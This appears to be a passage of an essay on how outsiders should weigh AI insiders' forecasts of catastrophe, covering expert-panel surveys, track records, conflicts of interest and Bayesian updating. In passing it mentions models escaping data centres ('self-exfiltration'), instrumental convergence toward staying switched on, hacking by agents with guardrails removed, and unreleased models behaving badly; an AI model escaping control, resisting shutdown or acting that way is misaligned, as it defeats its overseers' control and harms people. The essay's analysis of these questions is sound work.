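The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts about AI since 2025. Its members include more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

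In LEAP's first three rounds, different kinds of expert gave much the same answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the common belief that people in the industry expect faster progress than everyone else. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 20 of the panel's original 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If staff at the frontier labs do have different views, the results for the industry group as a whole could easily fail to show it.

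Company leaders' forecasts do differ from the panel's. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts from spring 2026. The researchers asked when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The two definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

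Karger and colleagues surveyed people about the economy in their own study, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published. They sent about 2,200 invitations to people at AI companies, and the final sample included 27 of them, along with 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The response rate was so low that it is hard to know whom the 27 represent. Most of the analysis also combines them with the policy researchers as "AI experts", so it provides little evidence about company employees in particular.

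The AI experts and the economists both expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030. When the researchers asked them to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median AI expert forecast annual growth of 5.3% by the late 2040s and the median economist forecast 3.5%. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1% to 10%, a wider range than the gap between the two medians.

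Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variation in AI experts' forecasts of economic growth for 2030 came from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounted for about 14% of the variation, and disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for only about 0.5%. Forecasts of catastrophe might not follow the same pattern. If they do, a lab's early knowledge of capabilities would resolve little of the disagreement, because most of it is about the effects of those capabilities.

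### Why the panel's 10% is not Hubinger's 10%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the LEAP panel's estimates of catastrophic risk from May and June 2026. The researchers defined a catastrophe as an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They asked for one set of estimates assuming that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and another assuming that it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were as follows.

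| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel's 10% in the bottom corner and Hubinger's "above 10%" measure different risks, so their similarity doesn't show that the experts agree with him. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and his figure already accounts for the possibility that progress is slow. The panel's figure is the chance, assuming rapid progress, of a disaster by 2100 that most of humanity could survive.

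We can still make a rough comparison. If progress is rapid, the median expert's figure for 2036 should lie between the 1% for 2030 and the 5% for 2050. The figure for extinction must be lower still, since extinction includes the death of a tenth of humanity. Hubinger is therefore at least twice as pessimistic as the median expert, and probably many times more. But the panel answered before most of the year's break-outs and mathematical breakthroughs became public, and its estimates may have risen since.

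The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the public put the chance at 35%. Some of the panellists who doubted that a disaster would go on to kill a tenth of humanity expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. Someone who trains models has no obvious advantage over a historian or a civil servant in predicting whether governments would react in time.

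### What a track record can show

Outsiders can now check many of the predictions insiders have made. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it didn't. Amodei's prediction for 2026 or 2027 still has a year left. In May 2025 he also warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, and that period hasn't ended either.

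The sceptics' record on predicting capabilities is worse. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions of this kind. LeCun built AI systems too, so his mistake also shows that builders can underestimate what AI will be able to do.

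Outside experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, and a quarter of the experts gave it 30% or less. AI has since proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could already manage 3 hours and 6 minutes.

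The labs deserve more credit than their critics for predicting capabilities, but some of their success reflects effort rather than foresight. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Lab staff who predict rapid progress are also working to bring it about. Their predictions are no less accurate for that, but their success is a poor guide to how well they would forecast events they do not control.

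Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) is the most careful public argument about discounting someone's judgment because of their record. Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a lab insider, but he did as much as anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, and people worried about AI defer to him. By 2022 he was writing as if extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

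Garfinkel's evidence was a series of bold predictions by Yudkowsky that had turned out badly. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined that a few programmers in a basement could have a crucial insight and, with little computing power, build an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world within weeks. Modern AI has instead needed vast amounts of data and computing power. By Kaplan's figures, better algorithms account for more of the recent gains than outsiders used to think, which supports Yudkowsky's view a little, but training Claude still takes far more computing power than he imagined.

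Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. He still thought they showed a habit of making dramatic claims with too much confidence. The nanotechnology example is the most telling, even though Yudkowsky was young at the time, because he was almost sure that a new technology would soon kill everyone, as he later was about AI.

A critic in the comments replied that people who pursue new ideas end up with mixed records, while many people with clean records have them because they never made a big claim. The critic argued that marking pioneers down for their misses rewards people who keep quiet or repeat what others think. In the critic's view, listeners should use deference mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, rather than to pick a probability.

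Garfinkel replied that having an important idea first and estimating its probability well are separate talents. Being the first to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously, for example, does not make someone the best judge of whether it is true. But he conceded that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved.

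I think Garfinkel is right that Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a reason to discount his near-certainty somewhat, and his critic is right that they are no reason to ignore his arguments. It is fair to treat Amodei and LeCun the same way. Judging someone's track record properly would require collecting all of their predictions before checking how they turned out, and doing the same for their rivals, because a selection of someone's best or worst predictions mainly reflects the views of whoever chose them.

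### Whether anyone is an expert on this

Perhaps nobody has the expertise outsiders are looking for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that nobody should rely on a probability without some basis for it. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no comparable theory of how AI develops. That leaves personal judgment, and they regard the resulting figures as feelings expressed as numbers. They also doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to such rare events, because nobody can measure how well forecasters predict them.

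Their argument applies equally to a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%. Karger accepts part of it, and told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events from people. But he thinks that people who debate AI policy already rely on probabilities, stated or not, and that writing the numbers down at least lets others see where they disagree. Narayanan later helped write LEAP's first report, so he evidently sees some use in asking for forecasts. I think Hubinger's 10% shows how worried he is, and that nobody should treat it as different in kind from 5% or 20%.

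Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after decades in the field. Hinton and Bengio came to fear that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun thinks the danger is close to nil. If knowing how to build these systems were enough to judge their risk, their views should be closer.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, examines how much the success of three pioneers should count in favor of their views on AI risk. They backed neural networks when most of their field had given up on them, which is evidence of good judgment. But they were drawn to the idea largely because it resembled the brain, and it probably worked for other reasons. Like almost everyone else, they also failed to foresee how fast AI would advance in the early 2020s. The post concludes that their views on AI risk deserve more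 weight than most people's, but much less than physicists' views deserved when they predicted the power of an atomic bomb, because the physicists could work out what would happen from a theory.

Cal Newport doubts the warnings on technical grounds. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble, and he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of coding agents at work, which found no high-severity incidents. He thinks last summer's hacking came from a small, unusual class of agents. These had hacking tools and few safety checks, ran for days unsupervised, and used models whose guardrails developers had removed.

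This is helpful for understanding the present danger, and it makes the problem look more fixable than talk of extinction does, but it is weaker on the future. The loop is simple, but what an agent can do depends on the model inside it, and the models keep improving. Newport's view that they are too uneven to become superintelligent is a forecast about the pace and limits of progress. Sceptics have the poorer record on such forecasts, and Newport has no more feedback about superintelligence than Hubinger does.

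People who build AI may also not know the arguments about risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. He asked how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. It is one of the basic reasons to think an AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

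Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 33% were that unfamiliar even with the alignment problem. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried, and industry respondents agreed more than any other group that people overstate catastrophic risks.

Field takes this as a sign that better explanations might change minds. He may be right, but the link could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which presumably attracts worried people. They knew somewhat less than the other respondents about some of the standard mathematics of machine learning. The survey had only about 18 respondents from industry and no separate figures for the frontier labs, so it can't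 show how well staff at OpenAI or Anthropic know these arguments. But an outsider can ask a particular insider how well they know them. An engineer who has never come across instrumental convergence may be right that the risk is small, but their opinion doesn't yet give anyone a reason to think the argument fails.

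## Which way do insiders' interests push what they believe and say?

An insider with good access and expertise can still mislead people, either because her beliefs are distorted or because she doesn't say what she believes. In a 1978 study, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken called the first problem knowledge bias and the second reporting bias.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town where the main employer's waste threatened a river, and about a lawyer running for mayor who gave a pro-environment speech. Some learned that he had past ties to environmental interests, which gave them reason to suspect a knowledge bias. Others learned that his audience consisted of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism, which suggested a reporting bias, since he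 might be telling them what they wanted to hear. Participants thought the candidate was sincere in the first case and insincere in the second, but they discounted his speech in both.

Much of the argument in September was about sincerity. If Hubinger means what he writes, he has no reporting bias, but he could still have a knowledge bias. People easily confuse the two. *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) suggests that even some persuasion researchers have treated biased sources as if they were untrustworthy.

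### The pressures on insiders

Insiders face pressures in both directions. The table sorts the main ones, but only roughly, because people who keep saying something often come to believe it.

| Pressure | Pushes towards | Main bias | Whom it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and salary | Usually reassurance | Knowledge | Executives, long-serving staff |
| Career inside the company | Reassurance | Both | Current employees |
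| Legal exposure | Usually reassurance | Reporting | Executives and official spokespeople |
| Press clearance | Reassurance | Reporting | Staff who give interviews |
| Wish to think well of one's work | Reassurance | Knowledge | Anyone who stays |
| Publicity | Alarm | Reporting | Founders and public figures |
| Rules that burden rivals | Alarm | Reporting | Executives and policy staff |
| Status among worried people | Alarm | Both | Safety researchers |
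| Recruitment of worried people | Alarm | Knowledge | Safety teams |

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that AI developers' interests push them towards reassurance. He lists what they stand to lose by admitting that their product may be unsafe, including career, reputation, funding and stock options. He says they also fear that a small concession could lead to a moratorium or a ban. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change.

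Those comparisons suggest a reporting bias, since Yampolskiy says the oil companies knew better. But he also quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, which describes a knowledge bias. A leaked memo may expose a company that lies, but no such memo will exist if its staff have convinced themselves that what they say is true.

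Owning shares is also a less reliable incentive to reassure people than Yampolskiy's list implies. Shares lose value if governments ban the product, but they may gain value if investors decide that anything so dangerous must be powerful. The law can discourage warnings, because an executive who writes that a product might kill people gives future plaintiffs something to quote, but it also requires a company selling shares to tell investors about serious risks.

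The wish to think well of one's work is harder to notice than a financial stake. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realize how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An engineer who has spent five years on a model would find it painful to conclude that nobody should have built it. Pride can affect outsiders too. Yampolskiy cites researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because they would feel less capable and valuable if a machine could outdo them.

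Press clearance affects what staff say without necessarily changing what they think. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies let only employees they trust not to cause damaging headlines speak to journalists. Press offices often ask for the right to edit podcasts. Staff learn to choose dull words, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from its data centre. He thought a company would probably stop giving someone permission to speak after one alarming remark, though he did not expect it to fire them.

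He regarded all this as normal corporate behaviour, worth accepting in exchange for influence inside the company. He also admitted that people who assumed he was speaking his mind on a recent podcast might draw false conclusions. In the same discussion, a former OpenAI researcher recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he kept the job. Looking back, he often couldn't name anything concrete that he had been right to fear.

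These rules clearly aren't the same everywhere, since Hubinger and Marks both said alarming things in public while working at Anthropic. But when a lab's researcher talks cheerfully about technical progress for an hour, listeners should not infer much from the absence of alarm.

Insiders can also gain from sounding alarmed. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng says he has watched people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. They may then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Someone could start by exaggerating a little for an audience and end up believing the exaggeration.

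Ng has public figures in mind, but safety researchers may feel the same pull privately if their friends and future employers are worried about AI. Such a researcher might lose standing by saying that the problem looks easier than expected, while a capabilities researcher at the same company might lose standing by saying that it looks harder.

Who joins and who leaves a lab affects the views its insiders express, even if nobody changes their mind while working there. Safety teams attract people who were already worried, as Marks says of himself. But Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who recognised himself in Ellsberg's warning, has said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. So the average p(doom) of staff at two companies could differ greatly even if they had seen the same evidence.

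### "Fear is marketing"

The claim that warnings are advertising combines several premises, some much stronger than others. The first is that talk of extinction makes a product look valuable. Ng says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that fear is an easy way to get attention and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to reckless competitors.

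It is plausible that AI companies use doomsday fears to attract money and engineers, especially when a company is young and has little to sell. In a December 2024 reply to this marketing argument, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the companies no longer needed such fears for that purpose, if they ever had. By then investors had ordinary commercial reasons to want shares in them.

A second premise is that fear leads to regulation that hurts rivals. Ng says companies that train large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release open models. Lovely points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. If those companies had been warning about AI in order to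 get regulated, they would have had reason to support it.

Anthropic's recent lobbying is harder to classify. The company wants a lower legal threshold for training compute, which would cover smaller rivals that the current rules don't, and probably more of Anthropic's own models. The request is consistent both with wanting to burden competitors and with sincerely wanting stricter rules.

The argument also needs a third premise, that insiders give warnings because of these benefits. Lovely's main reply is that most technology executives play down the risk. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Among the current leaders of the largest firms, he found that only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos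 called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most labs depend on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

Lovely also retells an episode from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet with him and several of Facebook's AI researchers, hoping to persuade Musk to talk less about the danger. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world by rushing into AI. At least one executive with a great deal at stake evidently thought that public fear of AI would hurt his business.

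I think this reply defeats the broad version of the argument, that the technology industry as a whole invented the fear of extinction for profit. It is weaker against a narrower version aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia profits whichever lab wins, and Amazon sells many other things. Both have little need to persuade anyone that a particular model is powerful enough to be frightening, so we can't infer from their leaders' calm what a specialised lab would gain from alarm.

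The founders' earlier statements are better evidence about the labs. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no OpenAI shares to sell, although he may already have hoped to start an AI lab. Lovely also asked an employee of a leading AI company whether its founders took the risk seriously. The employee said he had discussed it privately with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern was usually genuine. He is an insider too, but at least he was describing conversations that customers didn't hear.

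A company could profit from describing a real danger. So even if every earlier premise is true, critics are wrong to conclude, as they often do, that the danger is small. Ng is more careful than many who repeat his argument. He says that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses his own interest, his strong support for open-source AI.

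### Explanations that work in reverse

We learn little from explaining insiders' claims by their motives, because such explanations fit warnings and reassurances equally well. When a forum commenter suggested that AI developers exaggerate the risk because it makes their work seem important, another replied that they would benefit just as much from playing it down, through higher profits and a better public image. Wanting one's work to seem important could also explain warnings from experts on nuclear war or climate change.

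We learn more from a person's motives when their interests change and we can see whether their statements change too. Altman's statements changed between November 2023, when he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and September 2024, when he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that did not mention extinction. By then OpenAI was much closer to making a profit and had regulators to worry about.

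A cynic can say that Altman used fear to raise money and stopped when it became a liability. Lovely thinks Altman believed his early warnings and then came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. The two accounts differ on whether Altman was sincere in 2015, but in both, his later reassurance suited OpenAI's interests. Lovely grants that Altman may also have learned something about AI that made him less afraid. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would want to know what Altman was saying in private in 2024, or what reason he gave for changing his mind.

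### Leo Gao's list

In 2026 Gao wrote that the thinking of safety researchers inside the labs is "extremely distorted", and that people should consider this before joining one. When readers asked what he meant, he listed several distortions.

Researchers have an incentive to do work that makes models more capable or can go into a product. They also have an incentive not to think too hard about how a method that works now might fail as models get much stronger. They come to assume that helping the company move faster and win is good, which Gao considers especially common at Anthropic. They trust what they can see over abstract arguments, and would rather make tiny improvements to something big than attempt anything ambitious. They also overrate what people inside the labs know and dismiss work done outside.

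Most items on this list are knowledge biases that push towards reassurance. The preference for visible results matters most for catastrophic risk, because the case for worrying about superintelligence relies on arguments about systems nobody has yet observed. A researcher who sees well-behaved models every day and distrusts arguments about future ones will tend to feel reassured, even if nobody asks him to say anything comforting. Gao does think that outsiders on LessWrong, where he was writing, would benefit from a little more of this respect for evidence.

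As support, Gao says the typical lab employee often underestimates both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its alignment failures will be. This contradicts the common view that lab staff believe their own hype. But one reader replied that many other people have made the same mistakes about capabilities. If so, those mistakes may have little to do with working at a lab. Gao gave no figures, and some readers who were inclined to believe him still asked for concrete examples.

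Another commenter guessed that staff think their public models are well aligned because those models look good compared with unreleased ones that behave much worse. If so, access to more evidence could make an insider less worried about a given model than an outsider would be.

People at the labs can object that outside communities have distortions too, and that LessWrong, whose members have spent years discussing how AI might kill everyone, rewards pessimism and clever argument. Gao agreed that the forum is distorted in roughly the opposite direction from the labs. He suggested spending time in both places and trying to correct for both distortions, though he later said he thought LessWrong was much closer to sane.

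The commenter who had guessed about unreleased models distrusted this advice, because people can easily feel they are in the sensible middle when they also get to decide where the two extremes are. He believed the labs were more distorted than the people outside them, and that a careful investigator with no prior commitments would agree, but he admitted that such an investigation would be very hard to do. Averaging a lab's view with a forum's view gives the right answer only if the two are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either error.

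### When the company and its staff differ

A company's position can differ from what most of its employees believe. OpenAI's leaders have talked about extinction on and off for a decade, but Gao says that for most people a job is just a job. He compares his colleagues to Amazon employees, few of whom presumably have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size each year he had been there. New arrivals from Google or Amazon brought their old culture and tended to cluster together, so he thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to share a view.

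A company can also take risks that nearly all of its employees would reject. Financially, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, since either makes the shares worthless. Suppose that racing ahead carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, slowing down carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, and the two options are otherwise equal. A company that cared only about money would race, even though almost all of its employees would rather lose their jobs than risk killing everyone.

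Their preference may still have little effect. The company can hire people who agree with its plans or who dislike speaking up, and it can divide the work so that few people see the whole risk. An employee with objections may keep quiet because he expects the company to replace him with someone less scrupulous, and if everyone reasons like that, nobody objects. None of this requires bad intent. Gao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on fears of extinction, and he called the circumstances complicated. He said worried people had mostly left because they felt sidelined or unhappy.

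Many employees would say they want their company to win because a less careful competitor might take its place if it went bankrupt, and because a leading lab can use its influence to argue for good laws and show others that safety measures are affordable. This could be true of one company, but people at several competing labs believe it about their own employer, and most of them must be wrong about which lab is the most careful. The belief also lets them keep an interesting and well-paid job, so outsiders should suspect bias here more than almost anywhere else.

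The gap between a company and its staff also limits what outsiders can infer from official behaviour. The Google DeepMind researcher pointed out that the people who decide whether he may give an interview want to avoid bad publicity and have little to do with the people who decide how to train a model. A lab's openness with the press is therefore weak evidence of how careful or reckless it is.

### How sponsorship changes medical evidence

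To measure how much interests bias expert judgment, researchers need to compare experts with and without conflicts of interest working on similar questions. Medicine has plenty of both, because manufacturers fund some drug and device trials while governments and charities fund others.

Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers for the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Together the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

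Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. The sponsors may have influenced choices that those checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to test against. They may also have been good at picking products that work, in which case some of the gap isn't bias.

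More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with both industry and other funding.

Lundh and his colleagues also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* shows the same split between results and conclusions in animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The independent studies reported larger benefits, but 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. That difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

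This suggests trusting an AI company's measurements more than its summary of them. Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed in August are an example.

Trials are a poor comparison for what insiders say about extinction, however, because most of it is opinion. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) is a closer one, because it covers documents in which experts recommend treatments. Across all types of document, experts with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make a favourable recommendation (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For opinion pieces such as editorials the figure was 2.62, but the interval ran from 0.91 to 7.55, so the true effect could be very large or absent. Most of the underlying studies compared documents that also differed in other ways, such as which drug they discussed.

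Small samples can also produce large but imprecise estimates. Among reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight, three of the four funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that industry had not funded. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports this as a ratio of more than 17, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 127. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* is more sceptical, stressing that the effect of conflicts of interest on guideline recommendations is uncertain and that its confidence interval includes no effect.

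Very little of this research covers stakes other than money. The Cochrane researchers found one such study, which looked at 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines that a radiologist helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval again included no effect. Many of the pressures on AI insiders are also non-financial, including status, loyalty and belief in the work.

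Outsiders can't just apply a figure such as 1.3 from medicine to Hubinger's 10%. A drug company wants its drug to look good, so readers know in which direction to correct, but an AI insider may have reasons both to exaggerate and to minimise the danger. Medicine also has independent researchers who can run the same kind of trial, whereas hardly anyone outside the labs has comparable access to their unreleased models. The medical evidence is still relevant because it shows that competent people following good procedures tend to reach conclusions that suit their funders, and that the average shift is moderate.

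### Taking a client's side

The medical studies can't show whether conflicted experts believe what they write. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five hypothetical cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors 21%.

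No real client was involved, and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Imagining a client still made some difference, although the gap between the groups was not statistically significant when the auditors made their own valuations.

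The second experiment came closer to separating what people believe from what they say. In it, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. Only the experimenter would see the figure, and agents earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents wrote $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

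The agents could earn money by being accurate, and they had no client to please in private, so they probably believed their figures. Advocacy had given them a knowledge bias. They were partly aware of it but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The researchers had also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. The method of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. A third experiment paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well they knew their clients. The bias again appeared in every group. In that experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts',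 and only 25% were right.

If AI companies are similar, removing the money would not remove the bias. A safety researcher with no shares could still see things from the company's side, and a member of an outside group that exists to warn people about AI could see things from that group's side. Both could be completely sincere. But these were brief exercises with small bonuses, and most of the participants were new to the work. Years in a job might strengthen the bias, or experience and argument with colleagues might correct some of it. Among the auditors, longer experience made no difference to the results.

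### Why disclosure may not help

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for guessing the coins' value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

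Advisers helped estimators guess how much money was in jars. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators were warned of this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16.

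The researchers also had the advisers write down their own best guesses and paid them for accuracy, so the reporting bias can be measured directly. Advisers without a conflict suggested values within a dollar of what they believed. Those with a hidden conflict went $3.32 above their own guesses, and those with a disclosed one went more than $7 above. The conflicted advisers' private guesses were also higher, which would be a knowledge bias, but that difference could easily have been chance. People in this experiment mostly knew they were exaggerating, unlike the agents who privately misjudged the company's value.

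Cain and his colleagues offer two explanations for why disclosure made the exaggeration worse. Advisers may feel morally free to mislead someone who has been warned, or they may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore investigated both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The estimators did discount the advice, but by too little, and they did worse with disclosure than without it.

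Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure can help. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and often gave advice outside it, so listeners could see afterwards that they had lied. In another, the system automatically punished every liar once the listener had asked for sanctions. They say that most doctors with conflicts of interest honestly believe in the treatment they recommend, and that nobody can easily show otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction between a detectable lie and an honest bias is useful.

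Everybody knows that AI insiders have a stake in the subject, so in effect their conflict of interest is always disclosed. An insider who expects people to dismiss a warning as marketing has a reason to make it more dramatic, and a company that expects distrust has a reason to make its assurances firmer. No experiment has tested whether lab staff do either. But disclosure seems least likely to restrain insiders when they forecast extinction, because nobody can show that a probability given for 2036 was dishonest. It should work better for claims about what a model did in a test last week, if outsiders can inspect the records.

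## How should an outsider update on the word of a biased source?

The strength of an insider's claim as evidence depends on how much more often he would make it if it were true than if it were false. A claim can therefore be strong evidence even if the speaker is biased, and almost worthless even if he is sincere.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this idea into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

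odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that he would make it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The economist Paul Milgrom calls news that leaves belief unchanged "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

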